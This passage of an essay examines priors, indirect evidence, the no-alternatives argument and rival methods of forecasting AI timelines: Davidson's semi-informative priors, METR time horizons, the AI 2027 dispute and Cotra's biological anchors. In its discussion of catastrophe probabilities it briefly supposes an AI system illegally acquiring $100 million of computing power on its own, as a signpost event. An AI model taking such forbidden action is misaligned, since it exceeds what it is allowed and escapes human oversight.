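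The alternative has to be specific enough to assign probabilities to the data, which "something I haven't thought of" is not. It also has to allow for the way in which the original hypotheses are wrong. For Yang and Zhu's learner, a prior probability of 1% on a fair coin would be enough, since 1,000 tosses give that hypothesis an average advantage of about 22 bits over whichever biased coin fits better. In the polynomial example, higher degrees made things worse, and the program needed a hypothesis in which the noise varies from place to place.

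### Whether success can justify a prior

All these checks use past data to judge a prior that the learner wants to use on future data. Concluding that a prior which has done well will continue to do well is itself an induction and requires a prior, which is Hume's circle again. The bound on log loss partly solves this problem. If she starts with equal weight on ten priors and uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards those that predict well, her total log loss will never exceed that of the best one by more than about 3.3 bits, even if the future doesn't resemble the past. But all ten may be bad, and she still has to choose which priors to include.

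One answer is to prefer simple hypotheses. An older rule, to treat all possibilities alike, fails because its results depend on how we describe the possibilities. Hutter's example is a coin's chance of heads, p. A flat prior on p gives a 50% chance that p is below one half, while a flat prior on the square root of p gives 71%. Hutter argues that a prior based on program length largely avoids this problem, though the argument does not show that the world is simple. As with "green" and "grue", the choice of programming language also still matters when data are scarce. If translating between two languages takes 100 bits, people who use them can start up to 100 bits apart, and five bits of evidence would not settle a disagreement that large.

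A forecaster can instead point to her track record on similar questions, which other people can check. Hierarchical priors work this way. But it is hard to decide which questions are similar, since any new question resembles different past ones in different respects. Records are also usually short. It takes about 1,000 comparable questions to tell an 80% success rate from 75%, and few forecasters have answered that many.

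The philosopher John Norton denies that induction needs a general justification. On his material theory, particular facts justify particular inductions. A chemist who melts a few samples of bismuth at 271°C can conclude that all bismuth melts at that temperature, because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties. She can't do the same with wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. The theory fits the cases where strong priors have worked best, such as rotation symmetry for molecules, where physicists know why the assumption holds. An obvious objection is that people learned the fact about elements by induction too, so another fact has to justify that step, and so on. Norton replies that such facts can support one another, as the stones of an arch do. That may describe a mature science fairly, but it gives little help in a new field, where people know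 few of the relevant facts.

Permissivists hold that more than one prior can be reasonable, so the same evidence can leave more than one opinion reasonable. This view removes the need to find a single correct prior and explains how careful people can disagree. The philosopher Roger White objects that if the evidence allows both a belief and its opposite, someone who reasons her way to one of them seems no better placed to be right than someone who picked it at random. A permissivist can answer that her own prior seems to her the most likely to lead to the truth, though her opponent can say the same about his. With plentiful data the disagreement may not matter, because reasonable priors that exclude nothing important will often lead to similar conclusions. With scarce data, a permissivist can report the range of conclusions that reasonable priors lead to, but someone still has to decide which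 priors are reasonable.

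## How evidence reaches claims that cannot be tested directly

A learner with no direct data on a claim does not always have to rely on its prior alone, because evidence for a theory can also support the theory's other implications. Astronomers, for example, cannot directly measure the temperature at the centre of the sun, yet they agree closely on what it is. Their theories of gases, gravity and nuclear reactions have passed tests in places they can reach, and the same theories imply a temperature for the sun's centre.

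### Support through a theory

Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.8 if a certain theory is true and 0.2 if it is false. A learner gives the theory a probability of 0.1, so her probability for the claim is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

She then tests the theory on other cases, and the results raise her probability for it to 0.9. Her probability for the claim becomes

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

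She has observed nothing about the claim itself, but her tests gave 6.3 bits of evidence for the theory and, through it, about three bits for the claim. Further tests would add little, because even certainty that the theory is true would raise the claim's probability only to 0.8. If the claim depended less on the theory, with a probability of 0.55 if the theory is true and 0.45 if it is false, the same tests would have raised the claim's probability only from 0.46 to 0.54.

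Dardashti and Hartmann, in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, explain this kind of indirect support with the example of yellow fingers and heart disease. Yellow fingers are evidence of heart disease because smoking causes both, though changing the color of the fingers would not affect the heart. Once a doctor knows whether a patient smokes, the color of his fingers is no further evidence about his heart. The calculation above likewise assumes that the tests are evidence about the claim only through the theory.

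If the assumption is false, a result can support the theory and count against the claim. Suppose the theory is that a chemical kills a certain bacterium, and the claim is that it will cure patients. Dead bacteria in a dish support both. If the human cells in the same dish die too, the result still supports the theory but makes the claim less likely.

A more common problem is that two theories pass the same tests but give the claim different probabilities. Suppose theories A and B both predicted the test results, which were 81 times as probable under either of them as under the other theories. The claim has a probability of 0.8 under A, 0.2 under B and 0.5 under the rest. The results raise the combined probability of A and B from 0.1 to 0.9.

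| Prior odds of A to B | Claim before the tests | Claim after the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 52% | 66% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 to 4 | 48% | 34% |

The tests nearly eliminated the other theories but did not distinguish A from B. Someone who started with even odds on the two is exactly as confident in the claim as before. The people in the other two rows began four points apart and finished 32 points apart, entirely because they had divided their prior between A and B differently. More tests of the same kind will not make them agree.

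### How much evidence comes before the test

Some people think that a good theorist can be confident before the decisive test. In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington set out to test a prediction of general relativity during a solar eclipse. According to a story that may not be accurate, a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations contradicted his theory, and Einstein said he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct.

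Yudkowsky defended this answer in a 2007 essay on Einstein's arrogance. To pick one hypothesis out of 100 million equally likely ones, a person needs about 27 bits of evidence. A test that only one false hypothesis in a million would pass provides about 20 bits and would leave about a hundred candidates. Einstein must therefore have had a great deal of evidence when he first wrote down the right equations, or he would have written down others. Yudkowsky adds that Einstein is unlikely to have had only just enough to find the theory. If singling it out took 29.3 bits, it would be a strange coincidence for him to have had 29.5, which would have given him barely better than even odds of being right.

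Much of the evidence for general relativity came from requirements that its equations had to meet. They had to hold in any coordinate system, conserve energy and momentum, relate energy and momentum directly to the curvature of space and time, and agree with Newton's theory where gravity is weak. Only one set of equations meets these requirements, apart from the value of a single constant. Some of the requirements rested on centuries of observation, but the decision to describe gravity as curvature was far from obvious, and Einstein took years to work out the consequences.

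One objection is that Einstein might have been lucky, since many theorists have been just as sure of theories that failed. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were vortices in the ether, a fluid that physicists then believed filled all space. Physicists worked on the idea for about twenty years before most of them gave it up, and in 1903 Albert Michelson still wrote that it "ought to be true even if it is not". Yudkowsky's reply to the objection was that people don't propose quintillions of wrong theories for every right one. If even one serious theory in eleven is right, theorists must have had a lot of evidence when they chose which theories to propose.

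This reply is correct, but it doesn't justify as much confidence as Einstein had. If one serious theory in eleven is right, someone who knows only that she has come up with a serious theory should give it a probability of 9%. Her evidence has raised the theory's probability from one in hundreds of millions to 1 in 11. That is most of the evidence she needs, measured in bits, but she can still learn a lot from a test. To be as confident as Einstein was, she needs a further reason to think her theory is better than most, such as how tightly the known facts constrain it.

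Mark Xu argues in *Strong Evidence is Common* (2021) that people get large amounts of evidence all the time. When he tells someone his name, he supposes that the listener's odds on "Mark Xu" go from at most one in a million to 20 to 1. Those two words therefore provide a likelihood ratio of at least 20 million, or about 24 bits of evidence. In a far more extreme case, a friend sends a file of eight million coin tosses and says his robot made them, and the recipient's probability for that exact sequence rises from 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ to about 90%.

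These examples show that a tiny prior is no reason to give up on a hypothesis. They help less with claims that nobody can test, because in each example the evidence comes from someone who knows the answer. Going from improbable to probable is also much easier than going from probable to nearly certain. Hearing Xu give his name a second time adds little, since a man who lied the first time would probably lie again. Similarly, no message from the friend could make the recipient eight million bits more certain, because the chance of a bug in the robot is much too high.

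### When nobody can find a rival

String theory, which tries to unite gravity with the rest of physics, has gone experimentally untested for decades because the energies it concerns are far beyond the reach of any laboratory. Many physicists trust it anyway, partly because they have looked hard for an alternative and found none. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) sets out conditions under which such a failed search is evidence for a theory.

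Let T be the statement that the theory fits all past and future observations in its field, and F the statement that scientists have searched for a rival without success. Rivals have to satisfy the same theoretical constraints, fit the same data and make different predictions. Dawid and colleagues assume that:

1. if we knew the number of rivals, F would tell us nothing more about T;
2. the number of rivals is independent of how hard the problem is;
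3. a fruitless search never becomes more likely with more rivals, or less likely with a harder problem;
4. T never becomes more likely with more rivals;
5. for at least one pair of numbers that the scientist considers possible, the smaller makes both F and T more likely.

Write yₖ for the probability that there are k rivals, and tₖ and fₖ for the probabilities of T and F in that case. Then

P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = Σ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢ − fₖ), summed over all pairs with i < k

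No term in the sum is negative and at least one is positive, so F makes T more probable. Dawid and colleagues show that this holds even if there may be infinitely many rivals, as long as the scientist isn't certain that there are. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a version of the theorem without the second assumption.

The theorem guarantees some support but does not specify how much. Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 20% chance that her theory has no rival theories and an 80% chance that it has several. Her theory has a 90% chance of being right in the first case and 10% in the second. The problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If rivals exist, a search will miss them 10% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% of the time when it is hard. After a fruitless search, her probability that the theory is right rises from 26% to 37%, and her probability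 that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 77%. She has therefore learned more about how hard it is for physicists to find rivals than about whether her theory is right. Dawid and colleagues concede that this can happen and that it weakens the argument.

If she had given only a 1% chance that no rivals existed, the search would have raised her probability for the theory from 10.8% to 11.6%. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the formal argument cannot guarantee more than negligible support. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the priors the argument needs are plausible in a successful research field.

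A field's record can support a prior that a new theory has few rivals. From the 1980s, particle physicists believed that only the Higgs mechanism, which accounts for the masses of particles, could explain their data, and in 2012 experimenters at CERN found the particle it implies. Dawid and colleagues suggest that when several theories in a research programme have predicted well, a new theory of the same kind probably has few rivals. This is a hierarchical prior, like the one for bags of marbles, and it requires earlier theories that were testable. They point out that philosophical theories have no such record. Where a field lacks one, Kyle Stanford's history of unconceived alternatives is a good reason to expect rivals that nobody has thought of.

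Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, attacks the fourth assumption. He sees no reason why a theory's probability should depend on how many other theories could have done the same job, unless we treat theories like lottery tickets. His counterexample has ten equally likely hypotheses, five of which imply a background assumption. When evidence rules out one of the five, the probability of the background assumption falls from 50% to 44%. Van Basshuysen therefore lowers the probability of each of the four remaining hypotheses that imply it from 10% to just under 10%, so they become less probable even though they have fewer rivals.

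The calculation counts the same loss twice. The background assumption became less probable only because one of its five hypotheses was ruled out, and that is no reason to doubt the other four. Bayes' rule raises each of the nine remaining hypotheses to 11%. But his more general complaint has some merit. If an experiment refutes one hypothesis by casting doubt on something it shares with four others, those four can become less probable even though they have one fewer rival.

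### Asking for tests within reach

The economist Robin Hanson drew the opposite lesson from the difficulty of testing claims about the distant future. In *Test Near, Apply Far* (2008), written during a long debate with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI might improve itself, he argued that people should test an abstraction on accessible cases before they rely on it for remote ones. In the example at the start of this section, the theory's rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.9 would have to come from such tests. Without them, the claim's probability stays at 0.26, however well the theory explains what would happen.

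In a 2021 dialogue on AI capability gains, Yudkowsky relied on a deep theory of how goal-directed systems behave. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, similarly asked him what the theory had predicted in advance. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who understands the conservation of energy and can therefore reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without finding the part that won't work.

The comparison shows how a well-supported theory can settle a case that nobody has tried. It doesn't answer Ngo's question, which was whether the theory of goal-directed systems had a record comparable to that of the conservation of energy. Physicists trust that law after a very long run of successful predictions. A theory can also gain support by explaining facts that are already known. General relativity accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and this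 counted as evidence because Einstein had almost no freedom to adjust his equations to fit. If a theorist could have adjusted a theory to fit any result, the fit is little evidence for it. An advance prediction lets outsiders check that nobody adjusted the theory to match the result.

Critics of long arguments about AI risk also cite Hume, who warned in his essay "Of Commerce" against anyone who would "draw his arguments too fine, or connect too long a chain of consequences together". Even if each step in a ten-step argument has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. The critics conclude that people should learn about AI mainly by observing AI systems, and should be more uncertain about anything beyond what they have observed.

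Wider uncertainty doesn't make the conclusion improbable, since it may be true even if one step in the argument is false. Someone who is open to future evidence also can't start with too low a probability, because her present probability must equal the average of those she expects to hold later. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that she will one day have good reason to put the risk of catastrophe at 5% or more, she must already put it at 0.5% or more. Hume's warning therefore applies equally to someone who is sure that AI is safe and someone who is sure that it isn't.

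### Catastrophes without precedent

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, argues that evidence can't settle some of these questions at all. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks would all arrive at roughly the same value from the available evidence. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the earth is canonical because astronomers agree on how orbits work and each new observation narrows the range of possible paths. According to the essay, the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe is not canonical, because people disagree about the mechanism.

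The essay's example is a dispute between Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom compares building advanced AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today will eventually die without AI. Yudkowsky answered with a parable in which a cult welcomes an approaching asteroid, expecting it to bring immortality. The essay treats each view as a programming language in which shorter descriptions get higher probabilities, as under Solomonoff's prior. Someone who thinks in terms of AI systems with the wrong goals will find disaster simple to describe, while someone who thinks in terms of institutions and medicine may find it contrived.

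Suppose catastrophe has a probability of 90% in one group of models and 5% in another. If one framework favours the risky group by five bits and another favours the safe group by five bits, the first puts the total risk at 87% and the second at 8%. According to the essay, adding many moderate models need not close this gap, because a change of language can make whole groups of them more or less probable together, though the cost of translating between the two languages limits how large the gap can be.

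The essay's central premise is that evidence won't bring the two figures together, as it ordinarily would, because both groups of models predict the same history up to the catastrophe. The likelihood ratio between them therefore stays near 1. New events may even increase disagreement. If an AI model discovers a large number of security flaws in software, one person concludes that AI abilities are growing faster than our means of controlling them, while another expects the scare to lead to regulation before anything worse happens.

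In the comments, a reader objected that people can learn a great deal about algorithms, economics and politics by looking around, and that an ideal reasoner could use all of it to settle the question. People who argue about AI risk do appeal to such facts, and their opponents answer with others of the same kind. The essay's defence was that a large amount of data is not enough, because the data also have to distinguish between the hypotheses. According to the essay, rival frameworks do predict some things with different accuracy, but models are modular, so someone can combine the best available account of the present with either framework's predictions about the future.

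The essay assumes that the two frameworks predict the evidence equally well. This assumption is part of its definition of "evidential screening", and its main theorem assumes that screening holds. The theorem shows how far apart two frameworks will stay if the evidence can't separate them, which seems right. The essay later says that the screening property "proves" that data can't wash out the priors, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the actual evidence on AI can't separate the frameworks.

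The condition is also demanding because it applies to all the evidence together. If one group of models does better by only 0.01 bits per observation, a thousand independent observations provide ten bits, enough to outweigh the five-bit preference in the example. The essay claims that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged. That can't be true of a model in which catastrophe has even a 1% chance per year, since the probability of a thousand safe years would then be about 1 in 23,000. Only models that always place the danger further in the future would remain plausible.

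The argument from modular models would also imply that we cannot predict the path of an asteroid. Anyone can attach a false prediction to a successful theory, as with "grue", and the combination will fit past data equally well. An astronomer could keep the laws of gravity and add that they will stop working next Tuesday. We can still predict the asteroid's path, because the tested theory doesn't support the addition, which therefore gets a tiny prior. For AI, the question is whether a forecast of catastrophe, or of safety, follows from models that have done well on cases that can be tested or is merely attached to them. People can investigate that, although the answer may well be less clear than it is for asteroids.

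The security flaws example has a similar weakness. The two people disagree about whether a scare leads to effective regulation, and they can watch what governments do after one. That would help them, just as checking the labels on the test would have helped the two doctors.

The essay's second argument concerns definitions. Some writers define an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite record can show that a loss is permanent, since a recovery could always come later, so any workable test will misclassify some futures. This is a real problem for that definition, but it doesn't affect a claim with a date, such as that most people will be dead by 2100.

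The essay's remedy is sensible even if its premise is false. Rivals should agree in advance on an observable event that would have to come before the catastrophe, and on how it should change their views. The event it suggests is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power on its own. Suppose both sides agree that this has a 90% chance of happening within five years if the risky models are right and a 10% chance if the safe ones are. Both should then move 3.2 bits towards the risky models if it happens in that time, or 3.2 bits towards the safe ones if it doesn't.

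### One person's conclusion and public evidence

Evidence that justifies a conclusion for one person may not be enough for a government to act on. In a 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence, AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compares science to a court. A judge excludes rumours and a defendant's shifty manner, though both may be good evidence to a Bayesian. Science has similarly conservative rules about what counts, so it often reaches the truth later than some individuals do. Yudkowsky made the same distinction in *Einstein's Speed* (2008). A scientist who notices a strong regularity in old data has good reason to believe in it before it has passed the new test that her field requires.

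Cotra thinks the point of scientific norms is to find facts that people can agree on whatever their priors. Suppose people's prior odds on a claim range from even to 1 in 1,000. Someone at even odds needs 6.6 bits of evidence to be 99% sure, but making everyone that sure takes about 16.6 bits. When the evidence falls between those amounts, some people can reasonably be sure of the claim while others reasonably doubt it.

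The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. In their view, forecasters have no suitable set of past cases or tested theory to derive these probabilities from, so the numbers are personal judgments that look like measurements. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can check, and they cannot check a forecaster's personal prior.

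Cotra strongly disagrees with them about the size of the risk, but she has some sympathy for their position on policy because she expects that looser standards of evidence would more often lead to bans on vaccines than to careful rules for AI. Their objection seems right about a single number given without reasons, but it is weaker against a policy that makes sense across a wide range of probabilities, such as requiring companies to report dangerous incidents. Deciding to wait for better evidence also depends on some view of how much harm waiting will do.

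In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists came close to a consensus. Cotra thinks a delay like that could be fatal with AI, but that researchers could also reach agreement much faster than they did on the climate. People used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents or let them run unsupervised on the internet, and both have now happened. But scientific methods can have trouble keeping up with AI. In 2025 METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported a randomized trial in which AI tools seemed to make software developers slightly slower. When Cotra's colleagues tried to repeat the trial with tools from later that year, developers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to do their usual tasks without AI.

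## What priors and data each contribute to AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as a probability for each date. Forecasters can't test their methods against past arrivals of advanced AI, because there have been none. They have to rely on a prior, on indirect evidence such as the speed of recent progress, or on both. The best-known methods weight the two very differently.

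### Counting the years without AGI

Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) uses almost no data. He imagines someone who has been isolated since AI research began in 1956, and who has heard only how much effort goes into the field each year and that nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, without costing more than the human would. He asks what probability she should assign, in 2021, to AGI by 2036.

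Laplace's rule gives one answer. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After 64 failures, the chance that the next year also fails is 65/66, and the chance that the next sixteen all fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

That is 80%, which leaves 20% for AGI by 2036.

Davidson thinks this is too high, because the same prior would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely go that fast. The rule is also sensitive to the length of a trial. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%.

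His solution is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first trial, 1/N. After n failures, the chance for the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v)

where v measures how firmly she holds her first estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which N is 100. A hundred failures lower the chance to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson mostly sets v to 1, which makes the prior's effective sample size N. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is therefore worth 300 years of observation, and AI research has existed for 70.

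| First-trial probability | AGI in the first ten years | Yearly chance after 64 failures | After 70 failures | AGI by 2036, as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 1/66 | 1/72 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 1/164 | 1/170 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 1/364 | 1/370 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 1/1,064 | 1/1,070 | 1% |

With Davidson's preferred prior of 1/300, six more years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 1/364 to 1/370. The change is small because failure in any one year was nearly certain under every rate he takes seriously. The first 64 years provide 5.7 bits of evidence for the 1/300 prior over Laplace's, but only 0.6 bits for 1/1,000 over 1/100, although those two priors imply a tenfold difference in the problem's difficulty. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. Anyone who puts the chance of that much below 5% must have expected,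 before the research started, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

The result therefore depends mainly on N, which Davidson chooses by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do. He lists eleven major achievements of science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. He also considers how long mathematicians took to settle famous conjectures, and technologies that transformed work. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more.

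The estimate also depends on how a trial is defined. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work researchers have done, the central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. If it is a fixed percentage increase in the computation used for the largest AI system, the estimate is 15%, because Davidson expected computation to grow quickly, which would produce many trials in a few years. He gives each of the three definitions an initial weight of 30%, assigns the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible, and updates these weights on the failure to develop AGI so far. His overall estimate is then 8%, with a range of 1% to 18% under other inputs he finds plausible.

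An obvious objection is that the model ignores what AI systems can do, which is the most informative evidence. It counts a year as another failure to build AGI whether the best programs can barely hold a conversation or can win mathematics competitions. Davidson lists this among the model's weaknesses. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. Given the progress since then, it probably now makes them too low.

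The 8% probability of AGI by 2036 is intended as a starting point. A forecaster can update it by estimating how much more probable the progress of recent years was if AGI is coming by 2036 than if it isn't. If she thinks it was four times as probable, her 8% becomes 26%. The model behind the 8% cannot provide this ratio, which is the biggest source of disagreement about timelines.

### Extrapolating a trend

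Trend extrapolation relies mainly on recent data. Forecasters have used METR's time horizon more than any other measure. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

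If the horizon doubles every D months, the time until it reaches a target is

t = D × log₂(target / current)

METR's first analysis, in 2025, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and later estimates that rely on newer models are closer to four months. If a forecaster thinks the relevant target is a work-year of 2,000 hours, reaching it from 16 hours takes about seven doublings. She might also believe that doublings get easier, with the first taking four months and each later one taking 10% less time than the one before. The table gives the months until three possible targets.

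| Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | First doubling 4 months, each later one 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work-month (167 hours) | 14 | 24 | 12 |
| A work-year (2,000 hours) | 28 | 49 | 21 |
| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 49 | 86 | 29 |

The data help fix the starting point and the recent rate of progress. The forecaster has to supply the shape of the curve, the target, and the belief that a system which passes the target on METR's tasks would have the ability she is forecasting. These assumptions are part of her prior, even though the resulting forecast looks like a measurement.

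The starting point is also uncertain. In its May 2026 update of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its tasks. At 80% reliability, the same model's horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Reaching a work-year from there takes more than nine doublings, or 37 months at four months each, compared with 28 months from a 16-hour horizon.

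The assumption that doublings get faster caused a public dispute over *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over most of the work of AI research during 2027. In June 2025 a pseudonymous writer, titotal, attacked the model behind its timeline. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, then all the doublings there could ever be take a finite time, which with a first doubling of four months is

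4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting value. A forecaster who started from one second instead of 16 hours would reach a work-year only 16 months later, compared with 63 months later if every doubling took the same time. So a model of this shape hardly depends on the measurement that is supposed to anchor it. titotal added that the authors had given little reason to prefer this curve and that it fitted the past data badly.

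Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model. He and his colleagues kept the accelerating curve as a possibility. They argued that a person who can carry out a one-year project needs little extra skill for a two-year one, and that an AI that could handle projects of any length would have to pass every finite horizon on the way. This is a fair reason to expect some acceleration at some point, but the date depends on when the acceleration begins and whether 10% is the right figure, and the argument doesn't establish either.

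The authors did not take their dates solely from the model. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that when they began writing, the scenario's timeline was close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. He also says that a more detailed scenario is less likely to come true but gives people something specific to examine.

By August 2026 the group had largely come to see time horizons as a weak basis for forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when AI will reach a milestone they call Automated Coder, when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to this milestone, or whether any finite one does, and that people who disagree about the shape of the time-horizon curve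 get vastly different dates.

They now give most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the amount above 1:

t = D × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20, which give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months. This formula is less sensitive to the target than the one for time horizons, because people's guesses about the target differ less. Raising the target to 32, the figure in the group's full model, adds only four months.

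Measuring the current uplift is harder. Kokotajlo takes 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. That figure comes from the METR study that had trouble keeping its developers, and METR believes its estimates were too low. Anthropic employees' answers in an internal survey in April 2026 averaged 4. With an uplift of 1.04 and the other two numbers unchanged, Automated Coder is 44 months away. With an uplift of 4 and the doubling time of 3.5 months that the group derives from Anthropic's surveys, it is nine months away. Employees of an AI company may well overestimate how much its products help them. A constant exaggeration would affect the doubling time less than the level of uplift, but nobody knows whether it has been constant.

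The third anchor is the annual revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo finds it striking that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this makes him somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than agreement between three separate measurements would, because he chose the inputs to all three. He and his colleagues say they tried not to look at results while choosing, but admit they may have been leaning towards what they already believed. He also chose his five-month doubling time partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, so averaging forecasts from this circle counts some of the same opinions twice.

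### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors lies between these two approaches. As Epoch AI explains, she starts from a theory of how AI develops, in which the computation needed for training is the main obstacle, while Davidson assumes almost nothing about the process. She breaks the question into four parts: how much computation is needed to train a transformative AI system with 2020 methods, how fast better algorithms reduce that amount, how fast computation gets cheaper, and how much money somebody will spend. The forecast date is when somebody can afford more computation than the training requires.

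She had no direct data on how much computation would be required, so she estimated it from biology. If a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person performs about 10²⁴ by the age of thirty. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in the course of evolution performed about 10⁴¹. She gave most of the weight to several estimates between these, which were for a neural network of roughly the brain's size. Her median date was about 2050.

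The anchors are seventeen powers of ten apart, or about 56 doublings. If affordable computation, adjusted for better algorithms, doubles every year relative to what is required, the choice of anchor can move the date by 56 years, or by 28 years if it doubles every six months. Cotra's report is a structured prior. It still requires judgment, but it separates the judgments so that data may later inform each one.

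Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the biological numbers have no bearing on when AI will arrive. He argued that a machine will not use computation the way a brain does, any more than an aircraft uses energy the way a bird does, and that researchers do not yet know which method will work. He pointed out that Hans Moravec had used an estimate of the brain's computing power in 1988 to predict human-level AI for about 2010. Under Bayes' rule, learning how many operations a brain performs can't favour one date over another unless some hypothesis connects that number to the date. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the organization Cotra worked for, defended the report for a more modest use, bounding the date rather than pinpointing it. The evolutionary anchor is a plausible upper bound, since evolution was not a search for intelligence.

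As of 2026, the clearest failure in Cotra's model is an assumption unrelated to biology, that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two or three years. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over six years, halving every two and a half years reduces the computation needed about fivefold, while halving every eight months reduces it about five hundredfold. The newer estimate has wide error margins and concerns how well models predict text, which may not carry over to everything a transformative system would need. Still, Cotra greatly underestimated the rate of progress. She had already moved her median forecast to about 2040 in 2022.

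The structure made this mistake easy to find and to correct without changing the rest. The choice among anchors, which Yudkowsky criticized, has the widest range. It remains almost untested because no one can measure how much computation a transformative system takes until one exists.

### Two readings of the same progress

Forecasters who know all these methods can still disagree by decades. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue, AI safety researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski tried to find out why. Benson-Tilsen understood Demski to see about a 50% chance of AI that improves itself without limit by 2029, or, as he put it elsewhere in the dialogue, 60% within five years. Benson-Tilsen thought there was less than a 4% chance that what the leading companies were doing would lead to AGI by 2030.

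His argument runs as follows:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A computer doesn't contain such ideas unless someone puts them there, and people find them slowly, so before looking at the evidence one should expect AGI to be a long way off.
3. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of the ideas.
4. A forecaster should therefore be fairly uncertain, leaning somewhat towards earlier dates than she otherwise would.
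5. Uncertainty of this kind means spreading the probability over many decades.

Demski mainly rejects the third step. Companies have already changed their methods when the old ones reached a limit. They first trained models only to continue human text, then to produce answers that people rated highly, and from 2024 to reason at length on problems with checkable answers. Each change raised the limit on what training could achieve. He agrees that the models of the time did badly on new problems, but thinks larger models or better training might remove the causes. He also thinks AI needs only the abilities that speed up AI research, not every human ability, and that researchers who fail at something can try again.

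Benson-Tilsen does not think that the widening range of tasks AI can do shows that it can have new ideas. He grants that AI could speed up research, but doubts that it would more than double the speed of the part that matters. Most researchers never have the kind of idea he has in mind, so he does not expect more spare time to produce ten times as many.

They also interpret particular results in opposite ways. Demski says he became less inclined to see a deep limit in neural networks when he read about the BabyLM Challenge, in which small models trained on about as many words as a child encounters reached roughly the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen replied that this is still much worse than a child. Both descriptions are accurate, but Demski takes the result as evidence against the hypothesis that networks need vast amounts of data to learn anything at all. Benson-Tilsen was asking whether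 networks learn as people do, and the result changes little about that.

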